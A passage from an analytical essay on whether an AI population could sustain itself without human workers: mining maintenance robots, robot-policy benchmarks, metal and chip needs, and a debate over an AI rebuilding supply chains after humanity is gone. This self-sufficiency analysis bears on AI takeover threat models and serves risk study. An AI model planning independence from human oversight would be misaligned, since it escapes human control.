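| Refuelling | Opens the cap, connects the hose, fills the tank | Supply the fuel, supervise remotely | Yes, at several mines |
| Changing tyres | Grips and carries the wheel | Steer the machine, operate the nut tool | Yes, as a remote-controlled tool |
| Changing conveyor rollers | Lifts the moving belt and swaps the roller | Steer from nearby | Little evidence beyond tests |
| Relining mills | Removes and places the steel plates | Run the machines, fasten bolts, wash down | Yes, at a few large mills |
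| Inspection | Follows a route and records data | Choose routes, judge the results | Yes, but still uncommon |

Refuelling robots have got furthest. Several mines use Robofuel, a robot arm from Scott Automation, including one in the Pilbara where it refuels driverless Komatsu trucks, according to International Mining's *Autonomous refuelling solution for mining trucks from Universal Field Robots*. The maker of AutoFuel, a rival robot, says it fills a truck in about five minutes, compared with up to 30 by hand. A Robofuel user quoted in Scott Automation's *Autonomous truck refueling* (2018) reports a smaller time saving of about two-thirds.

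Robotic refueling may matter more for the travel time it saves than for the jobs it eliminates. According to *Robofuel robotic refueling*, a conventional fuel station needs at least one attendant at all times, and trucks can spend up to an hour a day driving to it. A station with no attendant can be placed inside the pit, closer to the trucks. Each one would also eliminate four or five jobs across all shifts.

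None of these figures is a success rate, which would matter more to an AI that had no people to help it. If 25 trucks each refuelled once a day and the robot failed at one connection in a hundred, the robot would need help about every four days.

Tyre changing is at an earlier stage. A tyre for one of the largest trucks weighs several tonnes and holds enough compressed air to kill. At Saraji, a coal mine in Queensland, fitters stand at a safe distance and control a machine that grips the tyre (BHP, 2018). An extra arm on the machine takes the weight of the powered wrench, but a person still uses the wrench. The maker of the *Haul Truck Wheel Changer* offers a remote-controlled machine that also tightens the nuts to a set force, though independent results for it are hard to find. Other crews use jacks. Mining Monthly's *Haul truck dislodges from jacks during tyre change* describes a haul truck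 that slipped off its jacks while two workers were removing its rear tyres. The truck crushed one of the jacks, and the workers narrowly escaped injury.

Conveyor rollers look like a better target, because a long conveyor has thousands of nearly identical ones. The Spidler robot lifts the belt and swaps a roller while the conveyor keeps running. Its developers tested it at Port Hedland, an iron-ore port, on a conveyor that carries 15,000 tonnes an hour. Each roller weighed about 40 kg and each square metre of empty belt about 400 kg, according to Mining Monthly's *Conveying innovation*. The operator had to stay within 100 metres. The developers planned to move the operator to a control room and then make the robot fully autonomous.

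The potential saving was large. Engineering News' *Spidler®* gives 69 minutes as the average cost of an unplanned roller change, which on the Port Hedland conveyor would hold up about 17,000 tonnes of ore. There is little sign that ports or mines have adopted the robot since 2014. One possible reason is that such robots are prohibitively expensive and liable to fail in heat, dust and dirt, as a patent application in the Canadian Patents Database describes them, though its inventor was promoting a different solution and had reason to be harsh.

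Underground, crews have had to lift the belt and reach across the conveyor frame for 33 kg rollers, in a cramped tunnel several miles long with few power points. Lift and Access' *Case Study* describes a lifting arm on a rail car that made the work easier, though people still had to do it. Sensors might reduce the work more cheaply. The company Vayeron puts them inside rollers to report failures, and says in Safe To Work's *A new era for conveyor safety* that mines replace more rollers than necessary because they change them in large batches.

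#### Relining a mill

Relining is a much bigger job, and companies have a strong reason to speed it up. According to Gwynn-Jones, Groves and colleagues in *Mill relining automation*, it keeps a mill idle for 2–5% of the year, and each idle hour at a large copper mill costs US$80,000 to US$200,000. They work for Russell Mineral Equipment, an Australian company that makes relining machines.

In its newest system, a mechanical arm removes the old plates and positions new ones to within millimetres, so workers no longer have to line them up inside the mill. Workers fasten the bolts from outside.

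At an Indonesian site with a mill 38 feet (about 12 metres) across, the new equipment cut liner replacement time by 29% and the crew by 32%, according to AusIMM's *Automation moves mill reline crews out of harm’s way*, an article by the manufacturer. If both reductions apply to the whole job, they cut its labour by about half (1 − 0.71 × 0.68 = 52%). The manufacturer aims to cut the replacement time by more than 50%. A manager at Freeport-McMoRan says in International Mining's *RME heralds ‘world-first’ semi-automated mill relining system deployment* that people still have to enter the mill for a few tasks, such as washing it down.

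Crews around the world have completed more than 30 relines with some of this equipment. Progress is slow partly because a mill needs relining only two or three times a year, so engineers get few chances to test improvements. Many heavy maintenance jobs are similarly rare, so a company or an AI will find it hard to gain experience of them.

#### Inspection by legged robots and drones

Inspection robots only have to move around and record what they find. At Kiruna, an iron-ore mine in northern Sweden, an operator in a nearby city controls Spot, a four-legged robot that carries gas sensors and a laser scanner into newly blasted tunnels. Where Spot cannot walk further, it releases a drone. A person then studies the data and decides whether the tunnel is safe. Earlier wheeled robots all suffered critical failures on the mine's rocks, mud and water. Spot coped with the rubble but kept falling on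 smooth floors until a software update fixed the problem. This account comes from Spot's maker, Boston Dynamics.

Spot can also navigate by itself. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (Gao and Awuah-Offei, 2026) tested it in a university's experimental mine in Missouri, with no light, radio network or satellite signal. The researchers first drove it round by remote control to make a map. It then reached its goal in all 20 runs, covering 717 metres in about 29 minutes without help. Twenty successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 86%, and the mapped area measured only 60 by 30 metres.

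Working mines now use such robots for routine rounds. Another four-legged robot, ANYmal, has inspected conveyors and milling machinery and photographed gauges at Vale's Cauê iron-ore mine in Brazil. Mining Technology quotes a researcher who thinks adoption is at an early stage, and a service company that lists deep mud and near-vertical ladders among the remaining obstacles. *Mariana Minerals rolls out automated inspection robot Spot at Copper One* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that the owner of Copper One, a mine in Utah, began using Spot in July 2026 for plant inspections that operators used to do on foot.

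There is much less to report on breakdowns. From 2019 to 2020, the Queensland University of Technology studied whether robot arms could repair mine vehicles on site. Its *Robotic Manipulation for Automated Maintenance* explains that vehicle automation had made good progress but that people still had to deal with breakdowns, which remains true six years later.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

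A general-purpose robot could in principle do jobs that are too rare or varied to justify a special machine. It needs a policy, the software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Until recently, developers trained the best policies mainly on recordings of robots at work.

*RoboDojo* (2026) tested ten such policies on pairs of real robot arms. The 18 tabletop tasks included stacking bowls, pushing tubes into narrow holes and plugging in a charger. Each policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people operating the arms remotely. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials. It stacked the bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in the charger. Experienced people operating the same arms succeeded every time.

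Those results date from July 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that turned out to be good at controlling robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within weeks, the model had painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that it also copied a new task after seeing one video of a person doing it. Learning from a single video could suit maintenance well, because a mine might have a video of a rare repair but not a hundred demonstrations.

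Huxiu also reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. When Astra tried to steer a four-legged robot directly, with 50 commands a second, it could not produce them fast enough and the robot ran for only five seconds.

Newer models have improved on this. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks, across five sets of robot tasks, that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every policy designed for robots. Performance on precision tasks also began to improve, after a year without measurable progress. But the robots remain slow, and the best policies still cannot do most of the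 tasks that use real robots.

Results on unfamiliar work vary widely with the task. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and then ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time, which was roughly the closest the test came to industrial work. Across all models, only five dishes went into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none of the models finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In another test that month, Robots' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation. The exam's tasks come from ordinary jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

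Robots tend to do worse in surroundings that differ from those they trained in. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test, one policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training. A muddy excavator in the rain would probably differ much more. However, Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot company Figure, announced that it had rented 30 homes its humanoid had never seen and released four hours of video of the robot doing chores there without new training. The video shows that such robots can work in unfamiliar places, but the company chose what to film, and the announcement gave no success rate.

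Factories shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth in shipments came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. Prices have also fallen. In 2024 the Chinese maker Unitree launched the G1, the model that Artificial Analysis simulated, from about $16,000. That version had no dexterous hands and ran for only about two hours on a charge.

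Manufacturers seldom publish how many hours their robots work between failures. This is a serious gap, because a robot that needs frequent repair might create more work at a mine than it saves.

### Is the problem the brain or the body?

Cotra suspects that poor cognition holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately. She does not rule out that their bodies are the bigger limit, and in Cotra and Lee she asks whether anyone could build a really good robot hand for $100 million.

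Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate. Their hands lack the touch sensors and fine control that people use to grip something without crushing it. Robots are also costly to keep running. He imagines a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

Their interviewer, Clara Collier, summarised a related argument about touch by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks argues that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so they have no data to teach a robot the skill. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots could combine other sensors, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

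The RoboDojo results support Cotra's view. The robot arms never plugged in the charger under software control, but the same arms did it ten times out of ten when a person operated them, so the failures came from the policy rather than the hardware. The progress since September also came from new models rather than new robot hands. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the pot by the handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands, so it had lacked knowledge of how to grip it.

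These results also count against Brooks's argument, at least for light objects. The people operating the arms could feel far less than they would with their own fingers, but they still fitted tubes into holes and a plug into a socket. Astra succeeded with the puzzle piece in only two of 20 attempts, but a person using the same arm might well have done much better, so the limited sense of touch may not explain the failures.

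But RoboDojo could not have shown that the arms were inadequate, because people had to demonstrate every task with those arms, which ruled out anything the hardware could not do. None of the tasks involved a seized bolt or a 40 kg roller. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, so hanging its whole weight from the end of a one-metre wrench would apply about 340 newton-metres, roughly half of what the wheel nuts on an ordinary lorry need. A powered wrench would solve that problem, as it does for people, but somebody or something has to hold it in place.

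The tyre handler, the Spidler and the relining arm are already strong enough for heavy planned work, and people supply most of the judgement. If an AI could operate these machines as well as people do, it could replace the operators without humanoid robots. This supports Cotra's view for perhaps the most physically demanding jobs in a mine, although other workers would still have to prepare the site and finish the work by hand.

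The evidence from mines favours Lee on durability. The wheeled robots at Kiruna failed, and roller-changing robots were never widely adopted. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that measures holes before miners fill them with explosive. When its developers tested it in hot weather at a Western Australian mine, the temperature inside its sealed casings could reach 100°C. Engineers have since made legged robots tough enough for regular inspection rounds. But walking and taking pictures puts much less strain on a robot than pulling at bolts all day, and it doesn't require hands, which would be exposed to dirt.

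Researchers could settle much of this by having an experienced mechanic remotely operate a humanoid robot to change a burst hose on an excavator. If the mechanic failed, the problem would be the robot's body. If the mechanic succeeded and could repeat the repair every day for a month, better software might be all that was missing. Until somebody runs such a trial, the evidence supports Cotra's view on light manipulation but doesn't show whether robots can repair breakdowns.

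Lee expects robot software to keep improving. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), he compares robotics to language models after GPT-3, the 2020 system whose potential took years to turn into useful products. So his argument against early self-sufficiency is mostly about the hardware and the cost of keeping it working.

### Redesigning mines for robots

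Robots would need less skill if engineers changed the equipment to suit them. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Mill relining is good evidence that redesigning parts to suit machines works. The relining system depends on plates and bolts that suppliers designed for the machines, and workers can fasten them without going inside the mill. Redesign is slow partly because, according to Gwynn-Jones and colleagues, some mines have to use up their stock of old plates before they can fit the new ones.

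Rollins, also writing in Skillings, explains that removing the cab from an electric truck lets designers arrange it around its sensors, batteries and maintenance access. The AT150, a cabless electric truck at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, drives equally well in both directions, so it does not have to turn round on narrow roads. Battery trucks also have no engine oil, fuel filters or exhaust to maintain. Rollins nevertheless expects mines to need more technicians and maintenance planners, and does not foresee a mine with nobody in it.

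Mines already treat some large parts, such as engines, as modules. Swapping a complete engine takes much less time than repairing it inside the truck, and the old engine goes to a workshop, where a robot would have good light, clean surfaces and fixed tools. This makes rebuilding the engine easier to automate, but somebody still has to do it. The underground robots that Wimal described for swapping worn modules are not yet on sale.

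Another option is to replace broken machines with spares instead of repairing them. Suppose a mine needs 25 working trucks, and each runs for 30 days before a fault stops it. Without repairs, the mine would use up about 304 trucks a year. With normal maintenance, a truck might last ten years, so the mine would need only two or three new ones a year. Replacing whole trucks would therefore take about 120 times as many, and most of those discarded would have needed only a new hose or sensor. Spares make more sense for cheap parts, or to keep the mine producing until a repair robot is free.

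An AI could accept some waste that a mining company could not, since it would not have to make a profit. But it would still have to manufacture the replacements, and every discarded truck would add to the metal it had to mine or recycle.

### Repairing the robots

Maintenance robots also need maintenance. If a robot works for *M* hours between failures, and each failure takes *r* hours of robot labour to fix, the robots spend *r*/*M* of their working time repairing each other. With invented figures of 50 hours between failures and ten hours per repair, that share is 20%. It falls to 2% if the time between failures rises to 500 hours. If that time drops to ten hours, the share reaches 100%, which leaves no time for work on the mine. This calculation excludes the work of making spare parts.

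Robots have lighter parts than excavators and can be repaired in a clean workshop, but the motors, gears and cables inside a robot's hand are small and delicate, and current control policies are still unreliable at fitting parts precisely. Designers could make a whole hand or forearm easy to detach, but the difficult repairs would still have to be done in a workshop.

Lee suggests that an AI could cope with robots that broke down every week if it needed only a thousand of them, because it could constantly repair or replace them. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers. The share of time spent on repairs does not depend on the number of robots, so a large fleet could maintain itself about as well as a small one if it had the parts.

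How practical it is to replace robots every week depends on how many there are. Replacing a thousand every week would take 52,000 a year, about the rate at which the world made humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Ten million would take 520 million a year, about ten thousand times that rate.

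## How much newly mined material an AI population would need

If people were gone, an AI could at first get metal from the buildings and machines they left behind. How long it could put off mining depends on what its hardware contains, how fast that hardware wears out and, most of all, whether the AI adds more hardware.

### What the hardware contains

Most of the metal in a server is steel. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the contents of a standard 15.8 kg rack server. AI servers need more copper and aluminium, but their makers keep the exact designs secret.

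Researchers have therefore had to dismantle the parts. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, analysed an Nvidia A100, a graphics card released in 2020 that became widely used in AI data centres. They ground up the card, dissolved samples in acid and identified 32 elements.

| Metal | Standard server | One A100 card |
|---|---|---|
| Iron (with its alloys, for the server) | 12,270 g | 46 g |
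| Aluminium | 1,420 g | 7 g |
| Copper | 1,000 g | 1,374 g |
| Tin | 60 g | 20 g |
| Silicon | – | 13 g |
| Tungsten | 10 g | – |
| Rare earths | 0.7–5 g | – |
| Gold | 1.2 g | 0.04 g |
| Tantalum | 0.3 g | – |
| Cobalt | – | 0.02 g |

An AI server typically holds eight such cards, which together would contain 11 kg of copper, 11 times as much as the whole standard server. About 95% of that copper is in the heat sinks, the metal blocks that carry heat away from the chips. The processor and its memory make up only about 13 g of the card's 1.5 kg. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) likewise attributes almost all the metal depletion from making these cards to the heat sink and circuit board. A heat sink still works after the processor fails, so an AI could reuse it on a new chip and need hardly any new copper.

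Among the minor metals, tantalum is used in capacitors, tungsten in tiny connections inside chips, gold on connectors and rare earths in the magnets of hard drives. The US Geological Survey's *Key Minerals in Data Centers Infographic* (2025) lists gallium, germanium and indium among the materials used in chips. Falk and colleagues designed one of their acid treatments to detect tantalum and gallium, but neither appears in their results, so the card probably contains very little of either. Other parts of the server, such as its power supply, may contain more.

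Most of the copper in an AI data centre is outside the servers. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) puts a data centre for AI training at 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, with only 2 to 7 of those tonnes in the servers. Most of the rest is in wiring, power distribution and cooling. Chinese AI data centres use 47 tonnes per megawatt because their operators duplicate the equipment in the power system. Cryptocurrency data centres don't need this duplication and use 21. An AI that could tolerate power cuts might therefore need only about half the usual copper.

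The figures for all metals together are less clear. Home's *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* cites a World Economic Forum estimate of 60 to 70 tonnes of minerals per megawatt. If 39 tonnes of that is copper, too little remains for the steel in the racks and the building, so the estimate probably leaves out most of the steel. Mining Weekly's *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the equipment needed to guarantee an uninterrupted power supply roughly doubles the metal a data centre needs.

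A humanoid robot weighing about 60 kg contains 4 to 8 kg of copper, by S&P Global's estimate, mainly in its motors, wiring and battery. Many robot motors also have rare-earth magnets.

### Data centres' share of world demand

Data centres use a small share of the world's copper, though estimates vary by a factor of two or more. S&P Global puts their use at 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, or 4% of world demand. Morgan Stanley forecast 740,000 tonnes for 2026, about 2.1%, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects only 512,000 tonnes in 2030.

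S&P Global counts part of the copper in the power stations and lines that supply data centres, which explains some of the gap. It also assumes that power shortages never delay construction. Several copper producers helped fund the study, and they benefit if investors expect a shortage.

The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* also gives the agency's forecasts for other materials. In 2030, data centres would need silicon equal to 2% of total 2024 demand, rare earths equal to 3% and gallium equal to 11%. Data centres therefore matter most for gallium demand, although copper gets most of the attention. FP Analytics (2025) gives the gallium figure as "up to" 11%.

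These percentages apply to a period of rapid construction, when most of the metal goes into new buildings. An AI population of constant size would need metal only for replacements.

### The yearly needs of a fixed population

Suppose 100 million AIs run on a million servers, each with eight AI chips, and ten million robots do the physical work. Each server uses 10 kilowatts including cooling, so the data centres have a capacity of 10 gigawatts, about 7% of the 151 gigawatts that S&P Global counts worldwide. The population, its power use and the equipment lifetimes are invented, but the copper figures follow S&P Global. In the table, the power supply is assumed to need two-thirds as much copper as the data centres, the ratio in S&P Global's forecast for 2040.

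| Equipment | Copper in use | Assumed life | Copper replaced per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (5 t per MW) | 50,000 t | 5 years | 10,000 t |
| Rest of the data centres (34 t per MW) | 340,000 t | 20 years | 17,000 t |
| Power supply (26 t per MW) | 260,000 t | 20 years | 13,000 t |
| Robots (6 kg each) | 60,000 t | 2 years | 30,000 t |
| **Total** | **710,000 t** | | **70,000 t** |

The world's mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The AI population would need 0.3% of that, less than the output of the imaginary mine in the first section. Robots hold less than a tenth of the population's copper but account for over 40% of the replacements, because they wear out quickly.

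The alternative to mining is the in-use stock, the metal already in buildings, cables and machines. S&P Global puts the copper in this stock at more than 450 million tonnes worldwide, about 20 years of mining. If the AI used 70,000 tonnes a year, that copper would last 6,400 years, even without recycling.

The example leaves out the factories, vehicles and machine tools that would make the replacements. If they held ten times as much copper as everything in the table and wore out at the same rate, the stock would still last nearly 600 years.

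The result for tantalum is similar. AI servers might contain ten times as much as standard ones, or 3 g each, and each robot might contain 1 g. At those amounts, the population would use up about 5.6 tonnes a year. World mine output is 2,500 tonnes a year (Friedline 2026, *Tantalum*). No good figure exists for the amount in use, but if products containing tantalum last ten years on average, it would be around 25,000 tonnes. That would last the AI population more than 4,000 years if it could recover all of it.

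### Getting metal out of scrap

Recyclers recovered half of the roughly 8.4 million tonnes of copper that reached the end of its useful life in 2025, according to S&P Global, which expects the share to rise to 66% by 2040. The rest is hard to collect because it is scattered among many products or mixed with other materials.

Scrap provides about 30% of the US copper supply, but most of it is factory offcuts, which are easier to recycle than discarded products because they are clean and already in one place. Flanagan's figures show that offcuts supplied 760,000 tonnes in 2025 and discarded products only 160,000 tonnes. Factories produce offcuts only while they are running, so an AI that took its copper from an abandoned city would have to rely on discarded products.

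Without people, though, the AI would not have to wait for products to reach the end of their lives. It could take the cable from an empty office block immediately. It could also start with the richest sources, such as transformers, and leave the wiring in walls until later.

It might even be worth stripping copper from the walls of houses. An American house contains roughly 200 kg, so the example population could meet its yearly need from 350,000 houses. If each house took a robot 100 hours, which is a guess, and each robot worked 5,000 hours a year, the job would occupy 7,000 of the ten million robots. That is 500 hours of work per tonne, compared with about eight hours per tonne for processing mined copper in the earlier estimate, which did not count labour at the mine itself. Scrap of this kind takes far more labour than ore, but a population of constant size needs so little copper that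 the work would still occupy few of its robots.

Stripping a building is also easier than repairing an excavator, because the building doesn't have to work afterwards. A robot that snaps a bolt can carry on, though it would need to take more care with chips, motors and solar panels intended for reuse.

Scrap metal would also let the AI skip much of the work at a mine and smelter. Wire mills can use the cleanest copper scrap, at about 99.5% purity, without refining it. Less pure scrap, at 94–97%, has to go through a refinery first. The AI would still need furnaces, casting machines and wire-drawing mills, and robots to maintain them.

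Minor metals are often harder to recover. A standard server is about 6% copper, ten times as rich as the ore in the first section's example, and with 1.2 g of gold it is also far richer than most gold ore. But it contains only 19 parts per million of tantalum, less than a typical tantalum ore. The AI would do better to remove the tantalum capacitors before shredding the boards. According to Friedline, most recycled tantalum now comes from manufacturing waste and scrap alloys.

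### Living on scavenged chips

Metal is only useful to an AI that can turn it into working hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online exchange in 2025 that an AI could go decades without making its own hardware by collecting finished chips and solar panels.

Byrnes asked his opponent to imagine that everybody on Earth had died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip, draws power from a solar panel and controls two robots. Every chip and panel the robots find allows another copy of the AI to run, and they can build more robots from salvaged parts. If one robot breaks, another repairs it. He wrote that solar panels work for 30 years and that graphics chips reportedly last for decades. The AI could find chips in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres.

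The AI would therefore have plenty of time to build a chip industry, which Byrnes thinks could be much simpler than the present one. Chip factories now print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever made. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns with simpler equipment, but so slowly that a company could never make money that way. An AI could fill square kilometres of warehouses with electron-beam machines and accept the slow production.

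His opponent replied that power generators would break down within weeks or months, and that the grid would realistically collapse within days. No repair or building project could continue without electricity. He cited two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies, but the claim is plausible because many power stations need regular fuel deliveries and people have to keep a grid's supply and demand in balance.

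Byrnes pointed out that his AI had a solar panel so that it would not need a grid. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and common parts. His opponent admitted missing the assumption, then conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

The concession covers an AI that already has capable robots and runs on very little hardware. Neither man showed that a real AI would start that way. A single 400-watt card running day and night would need about five ordinary solar panels and a battery. A 10-kilowatt server would need about 125 panels. The million servers in the example would need some 50 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the world already has more than 2,000. But the robots would have to move and rewire the panels and replace their inverters,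 which convert a panel's output into usable current and often fail after 10 to 15 years.

Another objection is that robots built from old car parts would be clumsier than the robots that made them, so quality would fall with each generation. Trials of robots building working robots from scrap are hard to find, so this remains an open question. The objection is probably a more serious problem for Byrnes than the grid is, because his AI starts with only two robots and one bad accident could stop it.

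#### How long chips last

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, puts chip lifespan at five to seven years, far lower than Byrnes's figure. Falk and colleagues found similar figures only in anecdotal reports, which gave upper limits of five years under heavy use and seven under moderate use. They settled on one to three years for cards in constant heavy use. Their strongest evidence is a study that followed a cluster of 18,688 Nvidia chips for nearly seven years and found that failures were concentrated around 2.8 years.

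That figure may understate how long the chips lasted. If it is the average age of the cards that failed, it leaves out any that were still working at the end. Data centres also run chips hard, because idle chips earn nothing. Falk and colleagues name high power draw and the resulting heat as major causes of failure, and say that lighter use and better maintenance can extend a chip's life. Byrnes's AI would run its chips well below their rated temperature and keep them free of dust. They would probably last longer as a result, but nobody seems to have measured whether they would last for decades.

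For bare survival the disagreement hardly matters, because the AI could keep most of its chips in reserve. The time its supply would last is:

*years = (chips in stock ÷ chips running at once) × life of each chip*

A stock of eight million chips, with 80,000 running at once, would last 100 years if each chip worked for one year and 600 years if each worked for six. Chips also deteriorate in storage, especially in a damp building, so the true figures would be lower. Byrnes's conclusion can still hold even if he is wrong about how long chips last.

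To keep all eight million chips running, however, the AI would need about 1.3 million new ones a year, assuming chips fail at random and last six years on average. Without replacements, 19% would still work after ten years and fewer than 1% after thirty.

The argument also depends on how much hardware each AI needs. If controlling one robot took 10,000 graphics chips, as some people in these debates suppose, eight million chips could run only 800 robots, which might be too few to build a chip industry before the chips wore out. The 10,000 figure looks much too high, since a single server can already answer many users at once.

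Byrnes's simpler chip factory would use electron beams instead of the machines that print the patterns, but the AI would still have to deposit, etch and clean each layer. According to Schön and colleagues, processing a silicon wafer takes more than 1,000 steps, about 300 chemicals and over 50 types of equipment. Millions of slow machines would also need much more metal and maintenance than a few fast ones.

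### Materials from few sites

An AI might have plenty of copper and still lack something that comes from only one or two places. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of the AI supply chain, marks 32 of its 109 stages as chokepoints, where a single company, country or site controls most of the supply.

The best-known example among raw materials is the high-purity quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon, which comes mainly from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Less pure quartz would contaminate the silicon. A crucible slowly dissolves in use, so factories throw it away after growing one or a few crystals.

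The eight million A100-class chips in the example would contain only about 30 tonnes of silicon. If manufacturing wasted nine-tenths of the silicon and each chip lasted five years, factories would have to melt 60 tonnes a year, which would take 200 crucibles a year at 300 kg of silicon per crucible. Other chips in the servers and robots might multiply that number several times, but a warehouse of crucibles or quartz could still last for years.

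Manufacturers can also do without Spruce Pine. They can make very pure silica from purified silicon compounds, which costs more, or grow crystals by the float-zone method, which needs no crucible because a heating coil melts a narrow band of a silicon rod that hangs free. This method cannot easily produce the widest wafers that modern factories use, but an AI that designed its own factories could use smaller wafers.

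Gallium differs in that its production is concentrated in one country for reasons that have little to do with geology. China produced 99% of the world's new gallium in 2025 (Schnebele, *Gallium*, 2026). But bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium almost everywhere, and the world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016. Home thinks shortages of gallium and germanium are likelier than a shortage of copper to delay data centres, mainly because China restricted exports in 2023, but an AI that had outlived every government would face no export controls.

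The AI population would still have to run an alumina refinery to get gallium. If bauxite contains 50 parts per million of gallium, a tonne of gallium takes at least 20,000 tonnes of bauxite. The example population might need six tonnes of gallium a year, or 0.7% of world output, judging very roughly from the International Energy Agency's forecast. Scrap would be a poor alternative because, according to Schnebele, the United States recovers no gallium from discarded products. Silicon can replace gallium compounds in some chips and solar cells, usually with a loss of performance, but Schnebele says the compounds have no effective substitute in many military devices.

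About two-thirds of the world's tantalum came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda in 2025, much of it from hand-dug pits. Australia mined only about 50 tonnes that year, but Friedline puts its reserves at 120,000 tonnes, enough for 48 years of world output. Capacitors can use aluminium, ceramics or niobium instead of tantalum.

The International Energy Agency gives gallium, magnet rare earths, graphite, tungsten and germanium some of its highest scores for supply risk. The scores reflect how few suppliers there are, how easily users could switch to substitutes and how important the uses are. They measure the risk to a country that depends on imports, which is a poor guide to the risk for an AI. A single supplier could even help an AI, since it would have only one site to learn to run.

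Many of Globaia's other chokepoints are in manufacturing. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and a single German firm makes their mirrors. An AI could stockpile quartz or gallium to delay its need for new supplies, but even with spare mirrors in storage, it would still have to learn how to make more.

### When the population doubles every year

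A growing population would use metal far faster than a stable one. If the example population doubled in its first year, it would need 710,000 tonnes of copper for new equipment and only 70,000 tonnes for replacements. After *n* years it would hold 0.71 × 2ⁿ million tonnes. It would therefore use up the world's in-use stock when:

*0.71 × 2ⁿ = 450, so n = log₂(450 ÷ 0.71) ≈ 9.3 years*

This assumes the AI recovers all the copper from its own worn-out equipment. Losing half of that copper would bring the date forward by less than a month.

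| Limit | Amount | Reached after |
|---|---|---|
| All existing data-centre capacity | 151 GW | 3.9 years |
| One year's growth and replacements exceed world mine output | 23 million t a year | During year 6 |
| Half of all copper in use | 225 million t | 8.3 years |
| All copper in use | 450 million t | 9.3 years |
| Copper in use plus known reserves | 1,430 million t | 11.0 years |
| Copper in use plus all estimated resources | About 5,450 million t | 12.9 years |

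The last two rows use Flanagan's figures for reserves (the copper that companies could profitably mine today) and for resources, which include deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not yet found. Even amounts this large would add less than four years.

Other things would run out before copper. The AI would fill every existing data centre within four years, and it would need new chips sooner than that because many of those data centres contain few AI chips. By the time it had used all the copper, its data centres would draw 6,300 gigawatts, nearly twice the world's current average electricity use. Gallium might become scarce during the sixth year, when the AI's growth alone would need more gallium than the world now produces.

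A smaller population could rely on scrap for longer. A population that started with Byrnes's two robots would need about 22 doublings to reach ten million. If the population doubled once a year, the AI could get almost all its material from scrap for those 22 years, provided that its chips lasted that long or it learned to make new ones.

An AI that only needed to survive could therefore leave the copper mines shut for centuries, as long as it could make chips and recycle metal. One that doubled every year from the size in the example would need chip factories within about four years and a large supply of newly mined copper within ten. If it grew by 3% a year instead, the copper already in use would last about 220 years.

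## Growth models of an economy without human labour

The yearly doubling of an AI population has so far been only an assumption. The pace would depend on how long an economy takes to build a second copy of its mines, factories and power stations. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated that time from government statistics in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts about an economy in which robots and computers have replaced every worker. He finds that such an economy could double in about 9 to 14 months, and that poorer ore would hardly slow it down.

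### A mine and a factory

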